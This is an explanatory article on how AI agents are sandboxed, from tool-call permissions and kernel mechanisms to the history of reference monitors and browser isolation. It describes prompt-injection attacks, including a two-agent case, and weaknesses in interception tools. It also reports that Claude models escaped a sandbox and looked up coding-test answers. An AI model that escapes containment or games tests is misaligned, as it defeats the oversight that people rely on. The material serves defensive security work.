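# Permission-mediated sandboxing of AI agents: how actions on files, networks and APIs are intercepted, and where containment fails

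## Agents, kernels, permissions and scope

Permission-mediated sandboxing limits what an AI agent can do to computers and accounts. An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to reach a goal. These tools let it read files, run commands, open network connections and call online services, often with the same access rights as the person who started it. In a permission-mediated sandbox, trusted software intercepts these actions before they take effect, lets through those the agent's task allows and refuses the rest.

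Operating systems have confined programs on this principle since the 1970s, and browsers and phones confine scripts and apps in a similar way. Unlike those programs, an agent does not follow steps that someone wrote out in advance. Steinder and Franke (2026) point out in *Towards an Agent Operating System* that an agent can behave differently from one run to the next on the same input, and that some of the results, such as a sent email or a deleted record, are irreversible.

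### The agent loop

The definition of an agent above is from the programmer Simon Willison. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) adopt it in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* because it includes the parts that every current agent has: a model that selects actions, tools that carry them out, and a loop that repeats these steps until the job is done.

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model in isolation as a function from a sequence of tokens (fragments of text) to a probability distribution over the next token. It has no side effects and no lasting state. The agent runtime, the ordinary software around the model, does everything else. It gives the model a list of tools, with a description of each and of the arguments it takes. When the model's output contains a tool call, a structured request such as "run this command" or "send this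 email", the runtime reads the request and carries it out. Anthropic's *How tool use works* tells developers, "The model never runs anything on its own." OpenAI's *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) likewise explains that a model that "uses a tool" has only proposed a call.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, prints an example of a tool call from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The call is a short record with the name of the tool (here the shell, the program that takes typed commands), the command, the folder to run it in and an identifier. The runtime executes the command and adds a second record containing the same identifier and the command's output. Then it sends the whole conversation, including both records, back to the model.

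Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes a session that starts with a request to fix the failing tests in one file. In the first turn, the model requests the test command, and the output shows three failures. It then requests the contents of the source file and the test file. In the third turn, it requests an edit and another run of the tests, which now pass. The fourth reply only reports that the bug is fixed, and the loop ends because the reply contains no tool call.

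If the runtime blocks a call, the model receives a rejection message in place of the result. According to Anthropic, it then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. Because a refusal does not halt the agent, its next request may try to reach the same resource by another route, so a check that covers only one route offers less protection.

It also matters whose machine runs the agent's commands. Claude Code runs them on the user's own computer. In the hosted service that Xu and colleagues describe, OpenAI forwards the model's shell commands to a container, an isolated environment with its own file system, and streams the output back. The loop is the same in both cases, but a mistake affects the user's computer in the first and the container in the second.

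### From a tool call to a system call

Suppose the model calls for the command `npm test`, which runs a JavaScript project's tests. The agent runtime is an ordinary program and has no direct hold on the disk or the network card. Those are in the charge of the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system. A program gets at them through system calls: requests to the kernel to open a file, start a process, use the network and so on. Ubuntu's *syscalls* manual page describes the system call as the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel, and Steinder and Franke call it the only legal crossing between the two. On a Linux machine the command then travels roughly like this:

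1. The model's output contains a call to the shell tool, with `npm test` as its argument.
2. The runtime parses the call and compares it with its rules. If the rules allow it, the runtime starts a new process, a running program with its own memory. One system call, fork, creates the process, and another, execve, replaces the program inside it with the shell.
3. The shell starts npm, and npm starts the test program. These are child processes, and each of them begins with system calls too.
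4. The test program opens and reads files, writes its results and perhaps connects to the network. Each of these steps is again a system call, which the kernel either performs or refuses.
5. The output returns to the runtime, which passes it to the model as the tool result.

The runtime can refuse the tool call at step 2, before any process exists, and the kernel can refuse a system call at any point after that. Claude Code uses both checks. According to Anthropic's sandboxing documentation, it evaluates permissions before any tool runs, while operating-system restrictions apply only to shell commands and their child processes. The University of Vermont's guide to Claude Code explains that the Claude Code process enforces the permission rules, while the kernel enforces the sandbox regardless of what the command tries to do.

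The two checks work from different information, so neither makes the other redundant. The runtime has the name of the tool, its arguments and the conversation so far, so a rule there can distinguish "run the tests" from "email this file". But a shell command reaches the runtime as text, and `npm test` reveals almost nothing about what the project's test script will do. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) object in *AgentKernel* to safeguards that inspect only a tool's parameters, because a process started inside the tool can do more than the call declared.

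The kernel, conversely, receives every request a child process makes for a file or connection, but not the reason for it. *AgenticOS* (2026) describes system calls such as open, read, connect and execve as neutral in isolation but capable, in combination, of expressing behaviour far beyond the original task. Zou and colleagues add that, to the kernel, malicious instructions hidden in a tool's reply are well-formed data that breaks no rule. They conclude that checks belong at the tool call, with system-call checks as a backstop.

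For some actions, only one of the two checks is useful. When a tool asks an online service to send an email, the service sends it from another computer, and the local kernel handles only a network connection. A sandbox can also leave some tools uncovered by design. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox applies only to its own shell tool, and that tools from MCP servers (add-on programs that offer an agent further tools through a shared protocol) have to supply their own safeguards. Li and colleagues tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI and found that access checks tended to belong to individual tools, so a limit on one tool did not necessarily apply to the whole agent.

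### Two meanings of "kernel"

Because tool calls resemble system calls, researchers have borrowed other operating system terms to describe agents. In this literature, "kernel" can now mean either an operating system kernel or its counterpart in an agent system. Pirch and colleagues treat the agent runtime as the kernel, tools as the system calls, and the model as the untrusted user. Zou and colleagues place an "agent kernel" above the traditional kernel, which still manages memory, devices and low-level isolation. *Governed MCP* (2026) states that "tool calls are the syscalls of the agent era" and builds its tool checks into an operating system kernel.

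Here, "kernel" on its own means the core of the operating system. "Agent runtime" means the trusted software around the model, even if a paper uses another name for it.

The distinction matters because the word "kernel" suggests stronger protection than an agent's runtime may provide. Hardware separates an operating system's kernel from the programs it serves. Pirch and colleagues studied open-source assistants in the style of OpenClaw, which run on a user's own machine and accept third-party add-ons. In many of them, the model, tools, memory and file access all operate within one trust domain. Li and colleagues searched today's agents for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating system textbooks. They judged that 11 had carried over with essentially the same meaning and that 65 were missing, most of them protections. Most of these judgments rest on documentation and design analysis,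 and experiments covered only 25 of the mechanisms, so the exact counts are less reliable than the general picture.

### Permissions, scope and prompt injection

A permission is a rule that allows a given kind of action on a given resource, blocks it, or requires a person to approve it. For example, a Claude Code user can write a rule that lets any command beginning with `npm run` execute without a prompt. Scope is the set of actions and resources that the agent's task and its owner allow. Permissions are explicit, but scope is mostly implied by an instruction like "fix the failing test" and what a sensible colleague would take it to include.

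Much of the difficulty in sandboxing agents comes from the gap between permissions and scope. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) contrasts agents with Android apps, which generally have a single purpose, so their developers can choose permissions to match. Users describe an agent's purpose in natural language, and it may change during the task. Any fixed set of permissions therefore only approximates the agent's scope. Permissions that are too narrow stop the agent from finishing, while permissions that are too wide allow actions that are out of scope. The paper treats translating a user's words into enforceable rules as an open research problem, and acknowledges that even a perfectly enforced policy may not capture what the user meant.

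It is firmer about who may set the rules. An authorised user, an administrator or the application's developer establishes the policy, and outside content cannot widen it. Attackers usually try to widen it through prompt injection, in which they place text in something the agent reads and the model follows it as an instruction. The attack works because the model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, file contents and tool results as one stream of tokens and cannot reliably tell them apart. Zou and colleagues sketch a case in which a comment on a proposed code change contains a hidden instruction. A reviewing agent reads the comment and stores a tainted summary, and a second agent later acts on the summary and releases malicious code.

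Mediation means checking a request before it takes effect, so that a refused request changes nothing. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* does not count a prohibited action as a security violation if the system blocks it before execution, so deceiving a model is not by itself a breach. A reference monitor is a mediator that nothing can bypass or alter and that is small enough to verify. A sandbox is an environment in which a program can reach only the resources granted to it. On an ordinary computer, a sandbox usually enforces this limit by having the kernel mediate system calls.

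### Where out-of-scope actions come from

In May 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* sorted the security risks of agents into three kinds. The first is malicious or careless misuse by users, who may ask the agent to bypass an annoying check or run a destructive command they do not understand.

The second is model misbehaviour, in which a model takes a harmful action that no one requested. Anthropic reports that Claude models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to complete a task, and have searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. The company writes that better models misread situations less often but are also more able to find unexpected paths to a goal, including paths around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

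The third kind is the outside attacker, who may use prompt injection or attack the runtime and its supporting software by conventional means. Training helps against injection. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. An attacker can make many attempts on an agent that regularly reads text from strangers.

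These categories can overlap. A developer who pastes in an attacker's prompt, believing it came from a colleague, is both the user and the attacker's channel. The overlap is a limited problem for containment, because a boundary can work without identifying the cause. Anthropic argues that credentials cannot leak out of the sandbox if they never enter it, whether the trouble started with a user, a model or an attacker. User misuse is harder to contain, since the user is often the person who sets the permissions. This is one reason to have rules that users cannot change. The University of Vermont notes, for example, that Claude Code users cannot override a refusal that an administrator has set.

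### An example: the failing test

A developer asks an agent to fix a failing test in a project on the developer's laptop. While working on it, the agent attempts five actions.

| Action | Typical system calls | In scope? |
|---|---|---|
| Read a source file in the project | open, read | Yes |
| Write a corrected version in the project folder | open, write | Yes |
| Download a package that the project needs | socket, connect, write | Yes, from the project's usual source |
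| Read a private key in the developer's home folder | open, read | No |
| Contact an unknown server | socket, connect | No |

To fix the code, the agent must read it and change a file in the project folder. But staying in scope doesn't guarantee good work. An agent that deleted the test would also be writing in that folder, and no rule about folders could allow one edit and block the other.

The package is the least clear of the five. If the project lists it and the tests need it, fetching it is part of the job. But the request covers only a particular package from a source the owner already accepts, not the whole internet. Xu and colleagues warn that unrestricted access can expose information to external websites and let an agent reach sensitive systems by accident. A package also brings in code and text written by strangers.

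The private key, a file that proves the developer's identity to other computers, is irrelevant to the test. Reading it takes the same system calls as reading the source file, so only the file's location and the task make one read legitimate and the other not. If the developer had asked the agent to log in to a remote machine, the key might well have been in scope. The unknown server is not part of the task either. The two actions are worse together because an agent that can read a key and reach any server can leak the key. Anthropic's documentation cites the theft of such keys as its reason for restricting the network as well as the file system.

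Any of the three sources of risk could have caused those last two attempts. The developer may have pasted in set-up instructions without reading them. The model may have failed to download a private package and searched for credentials that would give it access. Or the package may have included a text file that an attacker wrote for agents to read.

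## From the reference monitor to kernel filters, 1972 to 2021

When a kernel blocks access to the developer's private key, it applies an idea that a panel of specialists set out for the US Air Force half a century ago. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, because separate machines or top-level clearances for everyone cost too much. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported that no commercial system could do this safely. Existing protection put a barrier around the machine and its users, but the panel assumed that the opponent was a legitimate user already inside it who could write and run any program.

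### The reference monitor

Against such an opponent, the defence has to control what running programs can reach. Anderson calls a user or program that makes a request a subject, and the file, device or program that it wants to use an object. A table with a row for each subject and a column for each object holds the permitted kinds of access, such as read, write or execute. A reference monitor compares every request with this table. Anderson sets three requirements for the mechanism that does so:

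1. Nothing can tamper with it.
2. Every request goes through it.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

The requirements depend on one another. If some programs can skip the check, they become part of the security mechanism, so they must be tamper-proof and small as well. If the mechanism is too large to analyse, nobody can know whether it works correctly or whether every request reaches it.

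Anderson applied the requirements to GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer. The hardware kept each program inside its own area of memory. But to read from or write to a device, a program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check switched off. The operating system itself could not serve as the monitor because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse completely. It was also open to tampering, as several successful attack exercises had already shown.

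Anderson did not accept such exercises as proof of safety. Every known team that had attacked a system this way had got in, and a failed attempt would only have left the system's security unknown.

A monitor also has to protect itself from the programs it checks. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), explain how simple hardware can do this. A processor register holds the limits of the memory the current program may use, and the hardware checks every memory address against those limits. Only the supervisor, the forerunner of today's kernel, may change the register. A single processor bit marks when the supervisor is running. A user program can turn the bit on only through an instruction that also jumps to a fixed entry point in the supervisor, so it cannot gain the supervisor's powers and continue running its own code. System calls still enter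 the kernel in essentially this way.

Anderson's requirements also give a quick test for proposed agent safeguards. Li and colleagues conclude that rules written in an agent's prompt meet none of them. Text that the agent reads later may override such a rule, nothing guarantees that the rule is applied before each tool call, and nobody can analyse the model completely. A prompt rule may still make bad actions rarer, but it can't be relied on to prevent them.

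### Least privilege and complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder regard security as a negative requirement because the designer has to show that no route to unauthorised access exists. This is much harder than showing that an authorised route works. Since nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, they collected eight design principles that make flaws fewer and less serious.

Least privilege means that a program or user gets only the access its job needs. This limits the damage from an accident or error. Because fewer programs have each privilege, there are also fewer to check when someone misuses one.

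Saltzer and Schroeder defined complete mediation as the rule that "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The rule covers start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation, and it requires a reliable way to identify who is making each request. They were wary of systems that save time by remembering an earlier decision, because the authority may have changed since. Unix and its descendants relax this rule. They check a program's rights when it opens a file but not each time it reads from it, so a program can keep reading an open file after its permission is withdrawn.

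A third principle, fail-safe defaults, is the reason to prefer an allowlist, a list of permitted items with everything else refused. If someone leaves an item off an allowlist, a legitimate request fails and a user complains, whereas if they leave one off a list of forbidden items, the access succeeds and probably nobody notices. The other principles include keeping the mechanism small, requiring two separate keys for important operations, and making protection easy enough that people use it correctly. Saltzer and Schroeder offered all eight as warnings, not absolute rules.

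Least privilege assumes that someone can say what access a job needs. That was manageable for a payroll program, but it is hard for an agent given an instruction in ordinary English.

### Leaks and confused deputies

Even a perfect reference monitor may not prevent a leak. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. Working access checks let the program read only what the customer gives it, but it may still pass that data to whoever owns the program. The customer would have evidence if the program produced wrong results, but a leak generally leaves none. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

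In Lampson's simpler examples, the program might remember the data until the program's owner next runs it, write the data to a file the owner can read, or send the owner a message. It might also encode a few bits in the bill for its services, which the owner has to receive.

Others use features that nobody meant for communication. If a system prevents two programs from opening the same file at once, one program can send a bit by holding a file open or leaving it closed, and another can read the bit by trying to open the file. A program can also vary how heavily it loads the machine while a second program measures the slowdown. This signal is noisy and may be very slow, but suitable coding can make it reliable as long as the load has some effect on the machine. Lampson reserved the term "covert channel" for paths like this last one, which are not intended to transfer information.

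The simplest remedy is total isolation, in which a confined program calls no other program. Lampson rejected this as impractical because it would rule out even calls to the supervisor. A weaker rule allows calls to programs that are trusted or themselves confined. But then the trusted supervisor has to block every leak, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. For covert channels, the supervisor can force the program's visible behaviour to match the customer's specification, for example by slowing the program down. A less demanding option is to accept some leakage and limit its rate.

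Steven Lipner, a member of Anderson's panel, replied in 1975. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, he concluded that a system could close the storage and billing channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels would slow it unreasonably. Practical sandboxes have mostly tolerated covert channels in exchange for better performance.

For an agent, covert channels are probably less of a worry than legitimate ones. An agent that is allowed to contact a package server can include some text of its choosing in every request. Restricting the destination reduces the number of possible recipients but does not stop data from leaving inside a permitted request.

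Lampson's program works against its customer, whereas *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes damage done by a program that was not malicious and had no obvious bug. Hardy's "nearly true story" took place at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, which turned programmers' source code into runnable programs, kept usage statistics in a file in a system folder, so the staff gave it the right to write to files in that folder. The folder also held the company's billing records.

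Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which found that the compiler had permission to write to that file and let it proceed, so the billing information was lost.

Hardy could not find a good place for an extra check. The compiler should not refuse all output to other folders, because people have good reasons to send it there. It should not refuse output to the system folder either, because some users might have legitimate access to it. A list of sensitive files would need an update whenever someone added a sensitive file. The operating system's rules for opening a file also kept growing, and the last time Hardy wrote them out, they needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

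In Hardy's analysis, the fault arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own installation, and no way to specify to the operating system which authority to use for a particular write. Hardy's remedy was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder describe as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to an object. The user would give the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of a name, and the compiler would use a separate ticket for its statistics. A user without a ticket for the billing file could not direct the compiler to it. Hardy's team had built the KeyKOS operating system on this principle and had an interest in promoting it, but the diagnosis holds even if capabilities need not be the foundation of the whole system.

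An agent that obeys an instruction hidden in a web page is also a confused deputy, because it can read the user's files and the page's author cannot. This case is harder than Hardy's, in which the compiler's code kept its two outputs apart and lacked only a way to express the difference to the operating system. A model that has treated the page's text as an instruction may be unable to identify whose instruction a tool call carries out. Capabilities can reduce an agent's authority at any one moment, but they cannot supply that missing information.

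### Janus and the interception of system calls

By the mid-1990s, the untrusted program was often one the user had chosen to install. Web browsers passed documents to helper applications, such as the PostScript interpreter ghostscript. These programs were large, and their developers had not expected hostile input. Older versions of ghostscript let a malicious document start processes and read or write the user's files.

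Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues (1996), in *A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications*, wanted to confine such programs without rewriting them. They also wanted to leave the kernel alone, partly because a mistake in new kernel code could make the whole system less secure. Their tool, Janus, used a facility of the Solaris operating system that let one process observe and control the system calls of another. It worked as follows:

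1. Janus reads a configuration file with the rules for the helper. It then starts the helper in a separate folder, with limited memory and a cleaned-up set of environment variables.
2. The helper runs until it makes a system call that Janus monitors. Solaris suspends the helper and wakes Janus.
3. Janus examines the call and its arguments. It consults small policy modules, such as one for file paths and one for network connections.
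4. If the rules allow the call, Solaris performs it. Otherwise Solaris aborts it and returns an error to the helper.
5. If the helper starts a child process, Janus starts a copy of itself to monitor the child.

A monitored call went ahead only if a module explicitly allowed it. The sample rules always refused some calls, such as the one that attaches a new disk, and always allowed others, such as the one that ends a process. For calls like open, the decision depended on the file. Once Janus had allowed a file to be opened, it let the helper read and write without further checks, which avoided most of the overhead of monitoring.

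Goldberg and colleagues timed two helpers on nine films and seven PostScript documents, running each file 50 times with monitoring and 50 times without, and found no significant slowdown. Janus had about 2,100 lines of code, compared with more than 60,000 for ghostscript. They had less evidence that it was secure. They relied on its simple design and some basic checks, and asked outside experts to look for flaws.

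Janus's designers acknowledged that it suited only programs that needed few privileges. Their sample rules blocked all network connections except one to the user's display, which went through a filtering proxy, a relay that passes on only safe requests. A web browser would be harder to confine because it needs much wider network access. They suggested proxies for browsers too, but had no reliable way to make an uncooperative program use one.

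### Why interception is hard to get right

In *Traps and Pitfalls* (2003), Garfinkel looked back on several rewrites of Janus, by then a Linux tool, and concluded that earlier work had often described what such tools need incompletely or inaccurately. *System call interposition* (2025), lecture notes from MIT's operating systems course, still pairs the 1996 proposal with Garfinkel's review.

The best-known pitfall is the gap between checking a value and using it. Suppose a monitor reads a file name from a program's memory and approves it. The kernel then reads the name again and opens the file. If another process changes the name in between, or changes which file it refers to, the kernel opens a file that the monitor never approved. The kernel must therefore use the same value that the monitor checked. The later version of Janus met this requirement for call arguments by copying them into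 kernel memory before the check, which took about a quarter of its kernel code. It still could not support programs with several threads, which run in parallel and share the same memory and open files.

Developers of a monitor outside the kernel are also tempted to have it keep its own record of things the kernel already tracks, such as a program's open connections. The two records can become inconsistent. One such error remained in Janus for several years, although experienced Unix programmers had written the code and others had reviewed it.

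Other failures occurred because there are many ways to reach a resource. A program that is not allowed to open a file can sometimes reach it through another program that is, much as Tymshare's user did through the compiler. Blocking the obvious calls leaves these indirect routes open. Garfinkel examined several plausible rules for one problem with file names and found a gap in each.

Refusing a call can do harm. Some programs start with high privileges, then ask the kernel to remove them. If a sandbox refuses that request and the program ignores the error, it keeps running with privileges its developer meant it to lose. Garfinkel therefore preferred, where possible, to give a program a harmless private copy of a resource instead of an error.

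The main practical lesson was to have the kernel do more of the access checking. Janus and a similar tool, Systrace, had each added a kernel component of fewer than 2,000 lines and kept the rules in an ordinary program. Garfinkel also mentioned Linux Security Modules, a forthcoming set of attachment points inside Linux where new access checks could run, which Landlock later used. Researchers still study interception from outside. *Clair Obscur* (Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and colleagues, 2025) returned to its pitfalls and proposed a new tool, K23.

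### The parts that sandboxes use today

Linux now has several mechanisms for confining a program, each controlling something different. Apple's macOS combines most of these functions in one mechanism.

Namespaces limit which resources a process can refer to. Processes on a Linux machine ordinarily share one file tree, one list of processes and one set of network interfaces. To build a sandbox, a tool places a process in a new mount namespace, which has its own file tree. The tool attaches the project folder and the system files that the command needs, makes some of them read-only, and then starts the command. If the tool leaves out the developer's home folder, the path to the private key doesn't exist inside the sandbox. A new network namespace starts with no outside connection.

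Namespaces are coarse, however. They can provide or withhold a network but do not examine individual connections. They also leave most system calls available, so a confined program can still try to exploit a flaw in the kernel. Creating namespaces without administrator rights requires a user namespace, which some systems restrict.

Seccomp limits which system calls a process can make. The original version, from 2005, allowed only four. Since 2012, a process has been able to load a small filter that the kernel runs at the start of each system call. The filter receives the call's identifying number and its arguments as plain numbers. It can let the call proceed, make it fail with an error or kill the process. Child processes inherit the filter, and a process cannot remove it.

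A filter cannot follow a pointer, a number that gives the location of something else in memory. The open call contains only a pointer to the file's path, and the destination of a network connection is also behind a pointer. A filter can therefore block a whole type of call, but it cannot distinguish the source file from the private key. The restriction also keeps the filter from allowing a call based on text that another thread could change before the kernel reads it.

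Seccomp user notification, which Linux added in 2019, passes the decision to another program. The interface, which the Linux manual's *seccomp_unotify(2)* page documents, works in four steps:

1. A filter marks a call for notification, and the kernel pauses the thread that made it.
2. The kernel sends the details to a supervisor, a trusted process outside the sandbox.
3. The supervisor reads the path or network address from the paused program's memory and applies its rules. These can take account of things that the kernel has no record of, such as the agent's current task.
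4. The supervisor returns an error, supplies a result, or tells the kernel to continue with the original call.

The "continue" answer brings back Garfinkel's problem. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) explains that the kernel then reads the program's memory again, and another thread may have changed the contents after the check. The safe method is for the supervisor to copy the value once, check the copy and carry out the operation itself. For a network connection, it can obtain a duplicate of the program's socket (its end of the connection) and connect that to the approved address. This makes the supervisor part of the reference monitor, so Anderson's three requirements also apply to it. The supervisor also delays every call it handles.

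Landlock, which became part of Linux in 2021, lets a process restrict its own access. The process lists the kinds of access to restrict, adds exceptions, such as permission to read and write inside the project folder, and applies these rules to itself. From then on, the kernel refuses any listed access that no exception allows. Child processes inherit the restrictions, and a process can add further ones but cannot loosen them. None of this needs administrator rights. Files that were already open stay usable, so a well-designed runtime closes them before applying the rules.

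Landlock checks access inside the kernel, on the file the kernel has found, so a program cannot swap the path after the check. According to Wang and Zheng, the first version of the interface handled files, the fourth added rules for TCP ports (TCP is the protocol behind most web traffic), and the sixth, in Linux 6.12, added limits on signals and some local communication between processes. Landlock does not cover UDP, another common protocol. Port rules also do not restrict the destination, so permission to use port 443 allows a connection to any secure website.

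On macOS, the corresponding mechanism is Seatbelt, which Apple introduced in 2007. A sandboxing tool writes a profile, a list of rules such as "allow writing inside this folder" or "deny outgoing connections", and the kernel enforces it on the sandboxed process and its children. A single profile can cover files, processes and the network. Network rules can specify a port and distinguish the local machine from all others, but they cannot name a particular remote host. Seatbelt's status for outside developers is uncertain, because Apple has marked the command that applies custom profiles as deprecated and publishes little about the profile language.

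Within the operations they cover, all these mechanisms satisfy Anderson's first two requirements better than a rule in a prompt does. They do poorly on the third. GCOS III was too large at 300,000 instructions, and the Linux source code has tens of millions of lines. Much of that is drivers that any one machine never loads, but what remains is still too large to analyse completely. Wang and Zheng's tool, which combines Landlock with both forms of seccomp, relies on the kernel having no exploitable flaw.

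Host names need a different kind of check because a program normally looks up the name first, then asks the kernel to connect to a numerical address, and that second request doesn't include the name. A supervisor can look up the permitted names in advance and compare addresses, but an attacker's service may share an address with a permitted one. Sandboxes can instead use an egress proxy, a relay outside the sandbox through which all outgoing traffic must pass. The program gives the proxy the host name with its request. To check the content of encrypted traffic, the proxy must also decrypt it, which requires the program to accept a certificate from the sandbox.

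| Part | File path | Port | Host name | Content of a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Namespaces | Yes, by leaving files out of the tree | No, only network or no network | No | No |
| Seccomp filter | No | No | No | No |
| Seccomp user notification | Yes, if the supervisor opens the file | Yes, if the supervisor makes the connection | Only by comparing addresses | No, but it can redirect traffic to a proxy |
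| Landlock | Yes | TCP only | No | No |
| Seatbelt | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Egress proxy | No | Yes | Yes | Only if it can read the traffic |

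## How browsers confine scripts, from 1995

Janus confined the programs that a browser started, but by then the browser itself was running strangers' code. In 1995, Netscape added JavaScript to its browser, which let web pages contain scripts, small programs that ran as soon as the page loaded. Users don't install these scripts or decide to trust their authors, but the scripts run in the same browser where users have logged in to their bank or email accounts.

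Websites recognise a logged-in user by a cookie, a piece of data that the site stores in the browser and the browser sends back with later requests. Without some restriction, a script on any page could request the user's bank statement, and the browser would send the bank a valid cookie with the request. Brendan Eich, who invented JavaScript, recalls in *The Same-Origin Saga* (2012) creating Netscape's restriction, the same-origin policy, "under duress".

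### Origins and the same-origin policy

That answer became the same-origin policy, which lets scripts and pages interact freely only if they come from the same origin. An origin is the combination of scheme, host and port in a web address. For `https://bank.example/statement`, the scheme is `https`, the host is `bank.example`, and the port is 443, the default for `https`. The rest of the address is not part of the origin, so all pages at `https://bank.example` share one.

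*The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011), the internet standard that defines "origin", explains why the scheme matters. Someone who controls the network can alter a page that travels over unencrypted `http`. If that page shared an origin with the site's encrypted pages, a script added to it could read them. The host has to match in full because different people may run different parts of a domain. For example, a university's grading system at `grades.example.edu` should not trust student pages at `example.edu`. But the students' pages all share one origin, which the students may not want.

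Suppose a user who is logged in at `https://bank.example` opens `https://news.example/story`, and a script on the news page tries to interact with the bank.

| Attempt by the script | Result under the basic policy |
|---|---|
| Send a form to the bank | Allowed |
| Read the bank's reply | Refused, unless the bank's server permits it |
| Show the bank's page in a frame | Allowed, but the script cannot read the page |
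| Show an image from the bank | Allowed, and the script can learn its height and width |
| Load a script file from the bank | Allowed, and the file runs as part of the news page |

The same-origin policy restricts reading from other origins much more than sending to them. *Same Origin Policy*, a page by W3C, the web's main standards body, points out that a ban on sending would also ban links from one site to another. The policy still limits the form of a request. A script can fetch a page or submit a form across origins, for example, but it cannot use the request types that replace or delete a resource. The other server can allow reading by naming in its reply the origins that may read it.

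When a page loads a script from elsewhere, the script gets all of the page's authority. If the news page loads an advertising company's script, the script can read everything on `news.example` that the page can. In an attack called cross-site scripting, an attacker gets the same authority by slipping a script into a page, perhaps through a comment form that fails to filter its input. Barth traces this attack to the way browsers assign authority, which is by the page's address and not by the objects that someone has given the script.

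### The renderer and the broker

For more than a decade, the browser that enforced these rules was usually one program that had all the user's rights and processed pages and images from anyone. An attacker who found the right kind of error in its code could make the browser run arbitrary instructions, and then the same-origin policy offered no protection. When Google released Chrome, Chromium Blog's *A new approach to browser security* (2008) acknowledged that perfect code was almost impossible in a project of that size. Google therefore added a sandbox to limit what an attacker could do with an error.

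*The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, by Barth, Jackson and Reis, describes the design of Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is built. Its two main parts run as separate processes. A renderer interprets a page, runs its scripts and produces a picture of the result. A broker, which the paper calls the "browser kernel", has the user's rights and manages files, network connections, cookies and saved passwords. Roughly speaking, each tab has its own renderer.

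On Windows, the first system that Chromium supported, the renderer ran with a restricted security token. Windows compares a process's token with the access rules of a file or other object, and this token failed almost every comparison. Other settings restricted the renderer's ability to start processes or use the clipboard. To get anything from outside, it had to send a request to the broker. Uploading a file worked like this:

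1. The user clicks an upload button on the page.
2. The broker displays a file picker, and the user chooses a file.
3. The broker records that this renderer may upload that file.
4. If the renderer requests a file that the user has not chosen, the broker refuses.

The user grants permission by choosing a file, so the browser does not need to ask separately. The permission lasts until the renderer process ends.

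The broker also fetches web addresses for renderers, but it doesn't let most renderers request addresses beginning with `file:`, which refer to the local disk. It passes the user's keystrokes to a renderer only while that renderer's page has the focus. The broker downloads a site's small icon but sends it to a renderer for decoding, because image decoders have often contained exploitable errors.

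Barth and colleagues assumed an attacker who already knew of an unpatched flaw. The attacker also needed a domain name with a certificate, which cost about $5, and visitors. In an earlier study, the researchers had attracted a quarter of a million visitors for about $50. The design aimed to stop such an attacker from installing malware, stealing files or recording what the user typed in other programs.

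To estimate the benefit of Chromium's design, the researchers classified the 129 flaws that Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had patched in the year to July 2008. Of these, 54 let an attacker run arbitrary code. Of those 54, 38 were in parts that Chromium puts in the renderer, and another 11 would have been in the broker. Eight of the 11 came from poor checking of values passed to system calls. More sandboxing would not have helped with those eight, because some part of the browser has to make the calls. The researchers acknowledged that counting flaws is an imperfect measure. Because the flaws came from other browsers, the result is a projection of what the design would have stopped.

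Before Chrome's first public release, the team learned of a flaw that tested the design directly. The XML parser, which ran in the renderer, let a malicious document fetch content from addresses it should not have been able to read. The broker refused when the team tried this with a file on the disk, but it fetched the page as usual when they tried another website.

Chromium left enforcement of the same-origin policy to the renderer, so the broker could not tell when a renderer was violating it. An attacker who took over a renderer could act as any website, obtain every site's cookies and read every saved password. Barth and colleagues accepted this because stricter designs had broken too many existing sites. For the same reason, plug-ins such as Flash ran outside the sandbox with all the user's rights. The broker also had about 700,000 lines of code, compared with the renderer's million,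 so it was far from the small, fully analysable monitor that Anderson had called for.

### Spectre and Site Isolation

Attackers needed a flaw in the browser to take over a renderer, but Spectre, an attack that researchers disclosed in January 2018, works without one. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions will come next and runs them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it loaded may stay in its cache, a small, fast memory. A script can induce wrong guesses that leave traces of secret data in the cache, then time its own memory accesses to work out what the data was. This lets the script read memory in its own process that JavaScript gives it no access to.

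That memory often included other sites' data. A page could put another site's page in a frame, and both would share a renderer. Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document* says Chrome also reused existing renderers once it had created too many.

Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov (2019), in *Site Isolation*, compare three defences. Browser makers first made the clocks available to scripts less precise and disabled a feature for sharing memory between threads. This disrupted legitimate applications, including AutoCAD, and attackers could still build other clocks or amplify the signal. Changes to the JavaScript compiler slowed some workloads by up to 15% and could not cover every variant of the attack. The third defence, Site Isolation, accepts that a script may read its whole process and keeps other sites' data out of that process. It works through three changes:

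- Each renderer handles pages from only one site. If the news page shows the bank in a frame, the frame gets a different process.
- The broker records which site each renderer belongs to. It refuses requests for another site's cookies or passwords, and can shut down a renderer that makes them.
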